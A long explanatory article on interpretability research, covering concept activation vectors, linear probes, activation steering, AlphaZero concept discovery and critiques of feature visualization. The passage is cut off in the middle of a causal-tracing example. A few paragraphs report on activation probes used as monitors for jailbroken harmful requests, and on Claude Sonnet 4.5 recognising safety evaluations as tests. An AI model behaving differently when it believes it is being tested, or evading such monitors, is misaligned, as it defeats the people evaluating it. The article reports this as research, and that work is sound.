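# Been Kim and mechanistic interpretability: concept activation vectors, probes and critiques

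## How concept activation vectors work

Been Kim is a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies interpretability, or how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. According to her Google Research staff profile, *Been Kim*, she aims to develop methods that explain models after training and models that people can interpret from the start. She was first author, with six colleagues, of the 2018 conference paper that introduced concept activation vectors, a way to test whether an idea such as "striped" affects a neural network's decision.

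A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. For a given input, a layer's activations form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest logit.

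Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the internal parts and steps that produce it. Much of the field looks for circuits, sets of connected units that carry out an identifiable function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts reverse engineering, which splits the network into parts and then works out what each part does, with concept-based interpretability, which starts from a human concept and looks for something inside the network that corresponds to it. Kim's method is concept-based and does not identify circuits.

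### Probes and earlier work on directions

The basic tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to see whether a property can be read from them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named the tool and found that classes become steadily easier to separate with a flat boundary in deeper layers of a network. Language researchers had trained similar classifiers a year earlier, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

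The idea that a direction in activation space can stand for a concept predates Kim's work, and the 2018 paper does not claim it as new. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper's first posted version, cites work on word vectors from 2013 that tied dimensions to human concepts, and similar work on image generators. It also builds on *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues scored individual hidden units against a large set of labelled visual concepts and compared them with random combinations of units. Nicholas Carlini had trained linear classifiers on the logit layer for concepts that were not among the network's classes, and the acknowledgments cite this as one of the motivations for the work.

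A person must choose the concept beforehand and find well-labelled examples, so a probe cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for. Probes also detect only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that activations can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which other experiments then have to confirm.

In a space of m dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any m + 1 points, whatever their labels. A layer may have thousands of units, so a classifier trained on thirty photographs from each class is almost certain to split them perfectly, whether or not the layer represents the concept. The classifier should therefore be judged only by its accuracy on examples kept out of training.

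### From examples to a sensitivity

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to how a network recognizes zebras. They choose a layer and gather two sets of pictures, one of striped things and one of random things. The network doesn't need retraining, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes.

The method's first weakness is that these pictures are its only definition of "striped". In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different example sets lead to very different explanations of the same model, and that the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. A small demonstration in the original paper also shows how much the examples matter. When Been Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top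 three were pinstripes.

Next the analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the concept's side.

The third step separates the method from an ordinary probe. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for a picture x, and let h be the function that the rest of the network computes from those activations to the zebra logit. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises as each activation rises. The sensitivity of the zebra output to the concept, for that picture, is

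S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

which is the rate at which the logit changes as one moves the activations a very small distance along v. A probe shows whether the concept can be read from the layer. The gradient shows whether the output responds to that direction. The two can come apart: if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient at some picture is (0.8, −0.6), the product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A classifier might read the concept along v without a single error, and a small push along v would still leave the logit where it was.

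Researchers disagree about how strongly this derivative supports causal claims. Sharkey and colleagues list measuring a concept vector's effect on predictions among the remedies for the correlational weakness of probes. Barez and colleagues, who require causal claims of anything they call mechanistic, write that CAVs in general give no causal evidence about a concept's role. The stricter view seems better, because the derivative describes how the output would respond to a tiny push in a direction the analyst supplied. It does not establish that stripes in real images affect the zebra logit through that direction. Activation steering, which adds the vector to a running model and observes the result, is a more direct intervention.

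### From sensitivities to a score

One sensitivity concerns one picture. To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues count how often the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra pictures)

TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". Here is a layer with two units, a class with four pictures, and v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity S | Positive? |
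|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | yes |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 3/4. If the second gradient were a hundred times larger, (−100, 50), its sensitivity would be −20 and the average over the four pictures would fall from 0.475 to about −4.5, but the score would still be 3/4. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the concept's direction raises the output for nine pictures in ten, possibly by very little in each. The original paper mentions that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivities.

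Counting signs also means that a picture with sensitivity 0.001 counts in full and one with −0.001 not at all, so when a concept has little influence, a slightly different CAV can change whether many pictures count. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The score's variance, however, often stops falling because some pictures have sensitivities at or near zero. They advise averaging the score over several runs, each with a modest N.

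Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with that advice. They propose using all the examples for one CAV and replacing each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, the four pictures above contribute 0.73, 0.42, 0.86 and 0.66, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.67. Under their Gaussian model, a suitable α gives the same average score as repeated runs, but with about a third less variance. This looks like a clear improvement for borderline concepts, though it doesn't fix a badly chosen example set.

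The score is also useless at layers with nothing non-linear after them, because the gradient, and therefore the sensitivity, is the same for every picture. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Explainability* that any single CAV at such a layer must score exactly 0 or 1, and they exclude these layers.

### What the significance test can and cannot catch

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random pictures. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores and discard the concept unless the mean differs significantly from 0.5. They compare against 0.5 because reversing a CAV flips the sign of every sensitivity, which turns a score of s into 1 − s. CAVs that are equally likely to point either way therefore have an average score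 of 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues use a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures only.

The test is a good check on whether a high score is an accident of the random pictures. It does not measure how important the concept is. Over 500 runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean score of 0.52 would pass easily (t is about 4.5). The test also cannot detect a fault that is the same in every run, such as a flaw in the concept pictures. If all the "striped" photographs show animals, all 500 vectors will partly represent "animal", and the scores will still be consistent.

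Correlated concepts cause this problem. Nicolson and colleagues built a set of artificial images, called Elements, in which they controlled every shape, colour and texture. In one version all combinations were equally likely, and in another only triangles could be red. They trained a network on each version and examined the class "striped triangles", which by construction depends only on stripes and triangles. With the first version, only those two concepts scored high across several layers. With the second, "red" scored high too, because its CAV was closer to the one for "triangle", so the score alone cannot show whether the network used red. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not, because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. That conclusion is a little hasty, since perfect accuracy shows that the network can classify the images without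 red, but red may still add something to the logit.

Kim and colleagues expected related concepts to overlap, so they proposed relative CAVs, which take their negative examples from related concepts instead of random pictures. A relative CAV for stripes, for example, might use pictures of dots and meshes as negatives. Many of their reported results use relative CAVs. A high score then means only "striped more than dotted or meshed".

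The test also doesn't specify which layer to use. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has the same effect, for every input, as adding the other at a later layer. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be the sum of a linear function and a periodic function whose period is the earlier layer's CAV, which is very unlikely in a real network. In practice, scores from different layers can contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer of their network and a negative one at the next, although the classifiers could identify shapes at both layers with over 93% accuracy.

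Layers usually agree on the direction of a concept's influence, but conflicts are not rare. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0, when layers split evenly, to 1, when all agree, using only scores that had passed the significance test. Agreement averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on a standard photograph classifier, but was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively. They recommend testing several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and checking whether a CAV depends on where the concept appears in the picture. For example, a CAV trained on stripes at the left edge may represent only stripes in that position.

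### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first applied the method to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Of the textures tested, stripes mattered most for zebras, and red mattered for fire engines. At one layer "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but the significance test removed it. These results are reassuring but a weak test of the method, since they mostly confirm what anyone would guess. A more useful finding was that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", since nobody had trained the network on gender.

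For the class "dumbbell", Kim and her colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. "Arms" scored higher than the other concepts. This fits an earlier observation that images optimized for a network to classify as dumbbells tended to include an arm. Thirty pictures were enough in this case, but arms are easy to photograph.

The best evidence for concept activation vectors comes from an experiment in which Kim and her colleagues could estimate the right answer independently. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each, so that a network could learn to classify by the picture, the word, or both. They trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions, ranging from always right to replaced by random words. Then they tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied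 on the picture.

For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high in all four. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture and the score both rose with caption noise. The paper reasonably describes this ground truth as approximate. Accuracy without captions shows how well a network can do from the picture alone, but it is weaker evidence of how much a caption influences the network when one is present. Picture and caption are also much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts an analyst would care about.

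Another study used the same networks to test saliency maps, the rival technique, which marks each pixel by its influence on the output. Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw four images at a time with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The results are damaging to the two saliency methods in the study, but the study didn't compare them directly with TCAV, because no participant had to interpret a TCAV score.

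The last experiment examined a model that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe). At grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At grade 1, the model also responded to a type of lesion (HMA) that is more typical of grade 2. This was consistent with the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the lesion less weight at grade 1.

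That use of the method is attractive, but the evidence for it is one expert's judgment and scores that make medical sense. Nicolson and colleagues later found that unreliable CAVs can also produce sensible scores. They trained a melanoma classifier and built CAVs for the features dermatologists use. With random pictures as negative examples, the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. With pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they shared the same negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set could give meaningful scores. Yet many of the scores agreed across layers, and irregular features pushed the output towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would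 expect. The retinopathy scores came from relative CAVs, so their meaning also depends on which other signs supplied the negative examples.

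## From concept vectors to steering language models

TCAV calculates the effect that a tiny step along the concept vector v would have, while activation steering actually moves the activations along v as the model runs. A researcher replaces a layer's activations a with a + αv, where α sets the length of the step, and the remaining layers compute from the new values. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the researcher usually repeats the addition at every token.

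The effect of a tiny step may not predict the effect of a long one. Suppose a network's output equals its first activation but can never exceed 2. At a = (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so the sensitivity along v = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6. With α = 5, the predicted change is 5 × 0.6 = +3.0. The actual step leads to (4, 4), where the output is capped at 2, so the output rises by only 1.0. The sensitivity can also underestimate the effect. At (3, 0), the output is already at its cap and the sensitivity is zero, yet a step of −5v leads to (0, −4) and lowers the output by 2.

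Kim and colleagues classify TCAV as a perturbation method, but this is true only for infinitesimal perturbations. A high TCAV score is a reason to try steering along a CAV, but it gives little idea of how well steering will work. Steering is also imperfect evidence, because a large step can produce activations that no real input would.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Both methods assume that one direction can stand for a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent many concepts this way. Park and colleagues formalized it in a 2024 conference paper. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), they connected three meanings of "linear": the concept occupies a line in representation space, a probe can read it, and an intervention can change it.

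*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates their set-up. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x) at its last layer, and has a vector γ(y) for every possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). The concept "male to female" is linear on the output side if, for every pair of tokens that differ only in that respect, the difference between their vectors, such as γ(queen) − γ(king) or γ(woman) − γ(man), is a positive multiple of the same vector u. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) states the condition in this form.

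The other two meanings follow with a little algebra. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which equals k λ(x) · u for some positive k, so u works as a linear probe. Adding αv to λ(x) changes those log-odds by αk(v · u), so any v with v · u > 0 makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". A good steering vector should also leave unrelated concepts unchanged, so it must be perpendicular to their output-side vectors.

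Suppose u is (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for "English to French". Adding (1, 0) makes the output more female but also more French. Adding (0.8, −0.6) has nearly as much effect on gender and none on language, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore differ from the best direction for changing it, even if the hypothesis is exactly true. Park and colleagues convert one into the other with a "causal inner product", which redefines angles so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

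This version covers only two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. It also concerns only the last layer, where log-odds are exactly linear in λ(x) and the problem of long steps doesn't arise. Researchers usually steer at earlier layers, with much non-linear computation still to follow.

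A layer can represent far more concepts than it has units. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a network represents features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them, and shows that even when both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that so many directions can be only almost perpendicular, so they interfere, and a push along one will slightly disturb others.

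There is also evidence against the strictest reading of the hypothesis, that each concept corresponds to one direction. The same paper cites 2025 work on features that need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, repeat in a cycle, so a circle suits them better than a line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites research on "representation manifolds", or curved surfaces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The hypothesis looks sound as an approximation for many concepts, but much weaker as a claim about all of them.

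### Steering methods of 2023

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues developed activation addition. They subtract a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt, then add the difference to its activations while it responds to another prompt. The same year, Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a broader programme for monitoring and controlling models through their activations. One of its techniques, linear artificial tomography, finds the direction along which the differences between many pairs of activations vary most.

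In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful. Using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, they trained a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations in the "truthful" direction at every token.

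The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". With directions learned from 5% of the questions, steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better, at 49.5%, and combining the two methods reached 51.4%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%, with more of the questions available for training. Stronger steering raised the score up to a point, then lowered it.

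Li and colleagues compared two vectors for steering. The first was perpendicular to the probe's boundary, which is how Kim and colleagues define a CAV. The second was the difference in means, which is the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones. Steering along the probe's vector gave 34.8% and steering along the difference in means gave 42.3%, compared with 30.5% without steering and 31.2% for a random direction.

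A likely reason is that a classifier uses whatever helps it separate the examples. For example, a concept might raise only the first of two activations that otherwise rise and fall together. A good classifier will subtract the second from the first to cancel their shared movement, so its vector is close to (0.7, −0.7). Steering along that vector lowers the second activation, which the concept doesn't affect. The difference in means is (1, 0), which matches the concept's effect.

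### Did TCAV lead to steering?

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote both the TCAV paper and *Inference-Time Intervention*, but the later paper does not cite TCAV. It cites Alain and Bengio for probes and traces the idea of perturbing activations to text-generation methods from 2019. The only work of Kim's it cites is a paper on editing facts in language models.

The resemblance between CAVs and steering vectors is weak evidence of influence, because both lines of work could draw on word vectors and linear probes, which came before TCAV. Wattenberg and Viégas may well have carried ideas from one project to the other, but the citations don't show it. TCAV's documented influence is on Kim's own later research on chess, which cites it.

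### Reading a concept versus changing it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on a much larger scale. They had a language model write examples of 500 concepts, with 144 examples per concept for training. They then tested the methods at two layers in each of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

For detection, a method had to tell text that expresses a concept from text that does not, including text that uses a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one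 low grade reduces it sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0, and a single zero gives zero.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

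The linear probe is the method in this table most similar to a CAV. It ties for best at detection but is the worst at steering. Difference in means detects equally well and steers more than twice as well, which agrees with Li and colleagues, but it still steers far less well than prompting. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both tasks at once. Its much higher steering score suggests that the choice of direction is a large part of why the other two methods steer poorly.

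Detection was fairly easy in this benchmark, where a classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. High detection scores on such data are therefore poor evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept. The steering results are more informative. Prompting's lead over difference in means grew with model size, as the average score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while the average for difference in means stayed at about 0.24.

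Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main disappointment. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It needs no labelled examples of a concept, so in principle it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A person or another model then has to work out what each direction means and label it. The 500 concepts came from labels generated automatically in this way, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. When they used the training examples to choose the best SAE direction for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score stayed at 0.157.

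Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this test was unfair to SAEs. Using a supervised procedure to choose and label directions, they brought SAE steering close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. This substantially corrects the earlier result, because it means the dictionaries contained useful directions that the first test missed. But the procedure requires supervision, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could work without it.

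Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view from its own experiments. Neel Nanda, who leads its mechanistic interpretability work, discussed them in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The team tested whether a model's activations could be used to detect harmful requests, even when the user had added a jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to comply. Simple probes detected these requests about 99.9% of the time and beat SAEs. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing, but activations in earlier layers still indicated that the request was harmful.

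Nanda warned that the figure sounds more impressive than it is. The probes detected harmful requests rather than harmful intentions in the model, and few people have yet tried to defeat such monitors in practice. He nonetheless called himself "a big convert to probes", mainly because they take little enough compute to run on every request. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses about unfamiliar behaviour but perform worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows the concept. Kim and colleagues designed CAVs for cases where the concept is already known. Nanda's comparison therefore supports their choice to start from labelled examples, though it doesn't test the sensitivity score they built on top.

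Nanda's favourite example of useful steering is even simpler. Anthropic's safety tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had recognized that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that vector as the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from thinking of the evaluations as tests, so the researchers could resume measuring its behaviour. According to Nanda, the useful result came from a single pair of prompts, and more ambitious attempts at reverse engineering contributed nothing. However, one pair is a fragile basis for a concept because the vector captures everything that differs between the two prompts, so the usefulness of this crude vector doesn't establish that it means only "this is a test".

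### Concepts taken from AlphaZero

The TCAV paper ended with two suggestions for future work: finding concepts automatically, and using concepts from a superhuman network to improve human abilities. Kim pursued both with Lisa Schut, a former professional chess player. In their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't already have. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations.

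An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), used probes to look for human concepts in the program. It reported that many of them can be read from the program's activations, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) argued that this kind of overlap is not enough, because unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from concepts that only the machine has.

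The new method needs no human labels. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of moves that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be a layer's activations at step t of the preferred and a rejected line. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The inequality means that the concept must be at least as present throughout the chosen plan as in the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the sum small favours vectors that involve few units. Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off at later moves, to make it harder for a vector to fit by chance. They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

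Most of the vectors were of no use, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first was for teachability. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. A concept passed if the training helped. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter was for novelty. They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original set.

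Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases:

1. They solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, without any explanation.
2. They saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters improved at finding AlphaZero's move, which counted as the correct answer. Their scores went from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

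These results are encouraging, but the study was very small. Each grandmaster received different concepts, so each concept was tested on only one person, with about eight puzzles. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles would give an ordinary standard error across the concepts of at least 0.3. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

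The absence of a control group matters more. Schut and colleagues compared the concept positions with a random selection from AlphaZero's games when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players at this level. They call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it was the only case he knew of where people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model, and that chess is probably an easier setting than most.

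An analyst using a CAV starts with a concept that a person has defined and tests whether the network responds to it. The AlphaZero vectors were extracted from the network, and people then had to work out what they meant. This way nobody has to think of the concept in advance, but mistakes of interpretation are harder to catch. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind that puzzle went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues could explain the moves in each puzzle but could not say exactly what the puzzles had in common.

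## Testing feature visualization and claims about where knowledge sits

Units and vectors found inside a network come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. For image networks, they often use feature visualization, which produces a synthetic image optimized to activate a chosen unit or direction as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise and calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the activation. It then adjusts all the pixels a little to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. Researchers usually add constraints that make the result look more natural.

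A feature visualization is a single, extreme input, so an image full of feathers doesn't establish that a unit is a feather detector. That claim covers how the unit responds to every photograph, including those that barely activate it. The literature nonetheless encourages this inference. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier article that recommends visualizations as a way to "understand what a model is really looking for".

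Kim has also used feature visualization. In the 2018 paper that introduced CAVs, she and her colleagues optimized images to activate a CAV and checked whether the intended concept appeared. If feature visualization is unreliable, that check is weaker than it seems, though the better evidence for CAVs came from the experiment with captions.

*Don't trust your eyes* has five authors. According to its statement of contributions, Robert Geirhos led the project, and he conceived and ran the main experiment after discussions with Kim, who gave overall guidance. The paper shows that anyone who can alter a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while its behaviour on natural images stays nearly the same. It therefore advises against relying on visualizations to audit a model that someone else trained. Most networks have not been altered this way, however, and the paper's more important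 finding is about those.

### A sanity check on an ordinary network

Kim had already helped test saliency maps in a similar way. In 2018 she and her co-authors found that maps from a trained network were virtually indistinguishable from maps made after they randomized its weights. They later proved that some popular saliency methods can do no better than random guessing at showing whether a feature affects the output, as Kim explained in her December 2023 talk.

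To test feature visualization, Geirhos and colleagues visualized units in the last layer of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), where each unit stands for one class, so it is clear what it should respond to. They then fed the visualizations back into the network. If the image for "cat" captures how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For example, both should activate units that respond to paws.

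The researchers compared two images at a given layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's units by activation for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Only the order counts, so it doesn't matter that visualizations tend to produce much larger activations than photographs. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same results.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs activate some of the same units. The researchers therefore put it on a scale with two reference points:

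score = (r_vis − r_diff) ÷ (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if a visualization of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if r_same were 0.40, r_diff 0.20 and r_vis 0.22, the score would be 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1.

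The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise is unavoidable, since the program optimized each image to activate a unit at the end of the network. Geirhos and colleagues also note that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network produced them through the same processing. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

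The low scores in the earliest layers are only weak evidence against feature visualization, because Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may have different low-level features from a photograph. The scores in the middle layers matter more. Earlier research described units there as responding to parts of objects, so a good visualization of what makes something a cat should contain parts of cats.

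Even so, the conclusion is a little too strong, because the correlation weights every unit in a layer equally, though perhaps only a few matter for recognizing cats. A visualization could activate those few correctly and still score 0 if its strange colours and repeated patterns disturbed hundreds of others. Comparing only the units that contribute to the "cat" output would settle this. The experiment is good evidence that the network processes these images very differently from photographs, but weaker evidence that they contain nothing the network uses in photographs.

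The check also covers only the last layer of one network. Geirhos and colleagues had a good reason to choose that layer, since the right answer is known there, but researchers mostly want visualizations for hidden units, where it isn't. A visualization of a unit in an early layer passes through fewer layers to reach that unit, so its route has less room to differ from a photograph's. The results might be better for early layers, but the check doesn't test them.

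### Why a peak says little about the rest

Feature visualization looks for the input at which a function has its highest value, but knowing where a function peaks does not determine its values elsewhere. Generating the images better would not remove this difficulty, which Geirhos and colleagues set out in a series of theorems. Wieland Brendel, one of the paper's two senior authors, supplied the basic idea, and Blair Bilodeau proved the main results.

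Take images with just two pixels, p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two units that respond to them:

| Image (p, q) | Unit A: 0.9p + 0.1q | Unit B: 0.1p + 0.9q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Units A and B are both most active when both pixels are white and least active when both are black, so a perfect visualization would be the same for each. But A depends almost entirely on the first pixel and B on the second, and they respond in opposite ways to any image with only one white pixel.

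Someone who has seen only the two extreme images and their activations could always guess that a new image's activation is 0.5, halfway between the lowest and highest values, and never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the extremes is guaranteed to do better if the unit could be any function. The same is true if the function is known to be a neural network, even one trained to fit data, or is known never to decrease as its inputs increase. In these cases, one can't even be sure whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. Guarantees require knowing much more about the function, for example that it is a straight line with a single input.

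The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't measure how useful visualizations typically are. For every unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes and very different behaviour in between, but training may seldom produce it. The theorems also assume that a person has only the visualizations, whereas researchers usually look at real photographs that activate the unit as well. In the two-pixel example, seeing the response to (1, 0) would be enough to tell A from B.

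Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful, and recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They also advise combining them with natural images, but warn that people can manipulate that kind of evidence too. Exploration seems the right use, because an image full of feathers is a good reason to test whether a unit responds to feathers, and the test can provide the evidence that the image can't.

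### Finding a fact and changing it

A different kind of claim, made about language models, is that a model stores a particular fact in a particular place. Kim and her colleagues ended up testing this claim after setting out to locate ethical knowledge in a model and edit it to make the model more ethical, as Kim (2023) explained in *Model Interpretability & Editing*, a lecture at Stanford. They began by implementing an existing method for locating and editing facts, ran repeated sanity checks on it, and wrote a completely different paper from the one they had planned.

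The existing method came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Its first part, causal tracing, estimates which parts of a model carry a fact. One prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and saves the output of every layer at every token. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
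2. The researcher runs it again with random noise added to the representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
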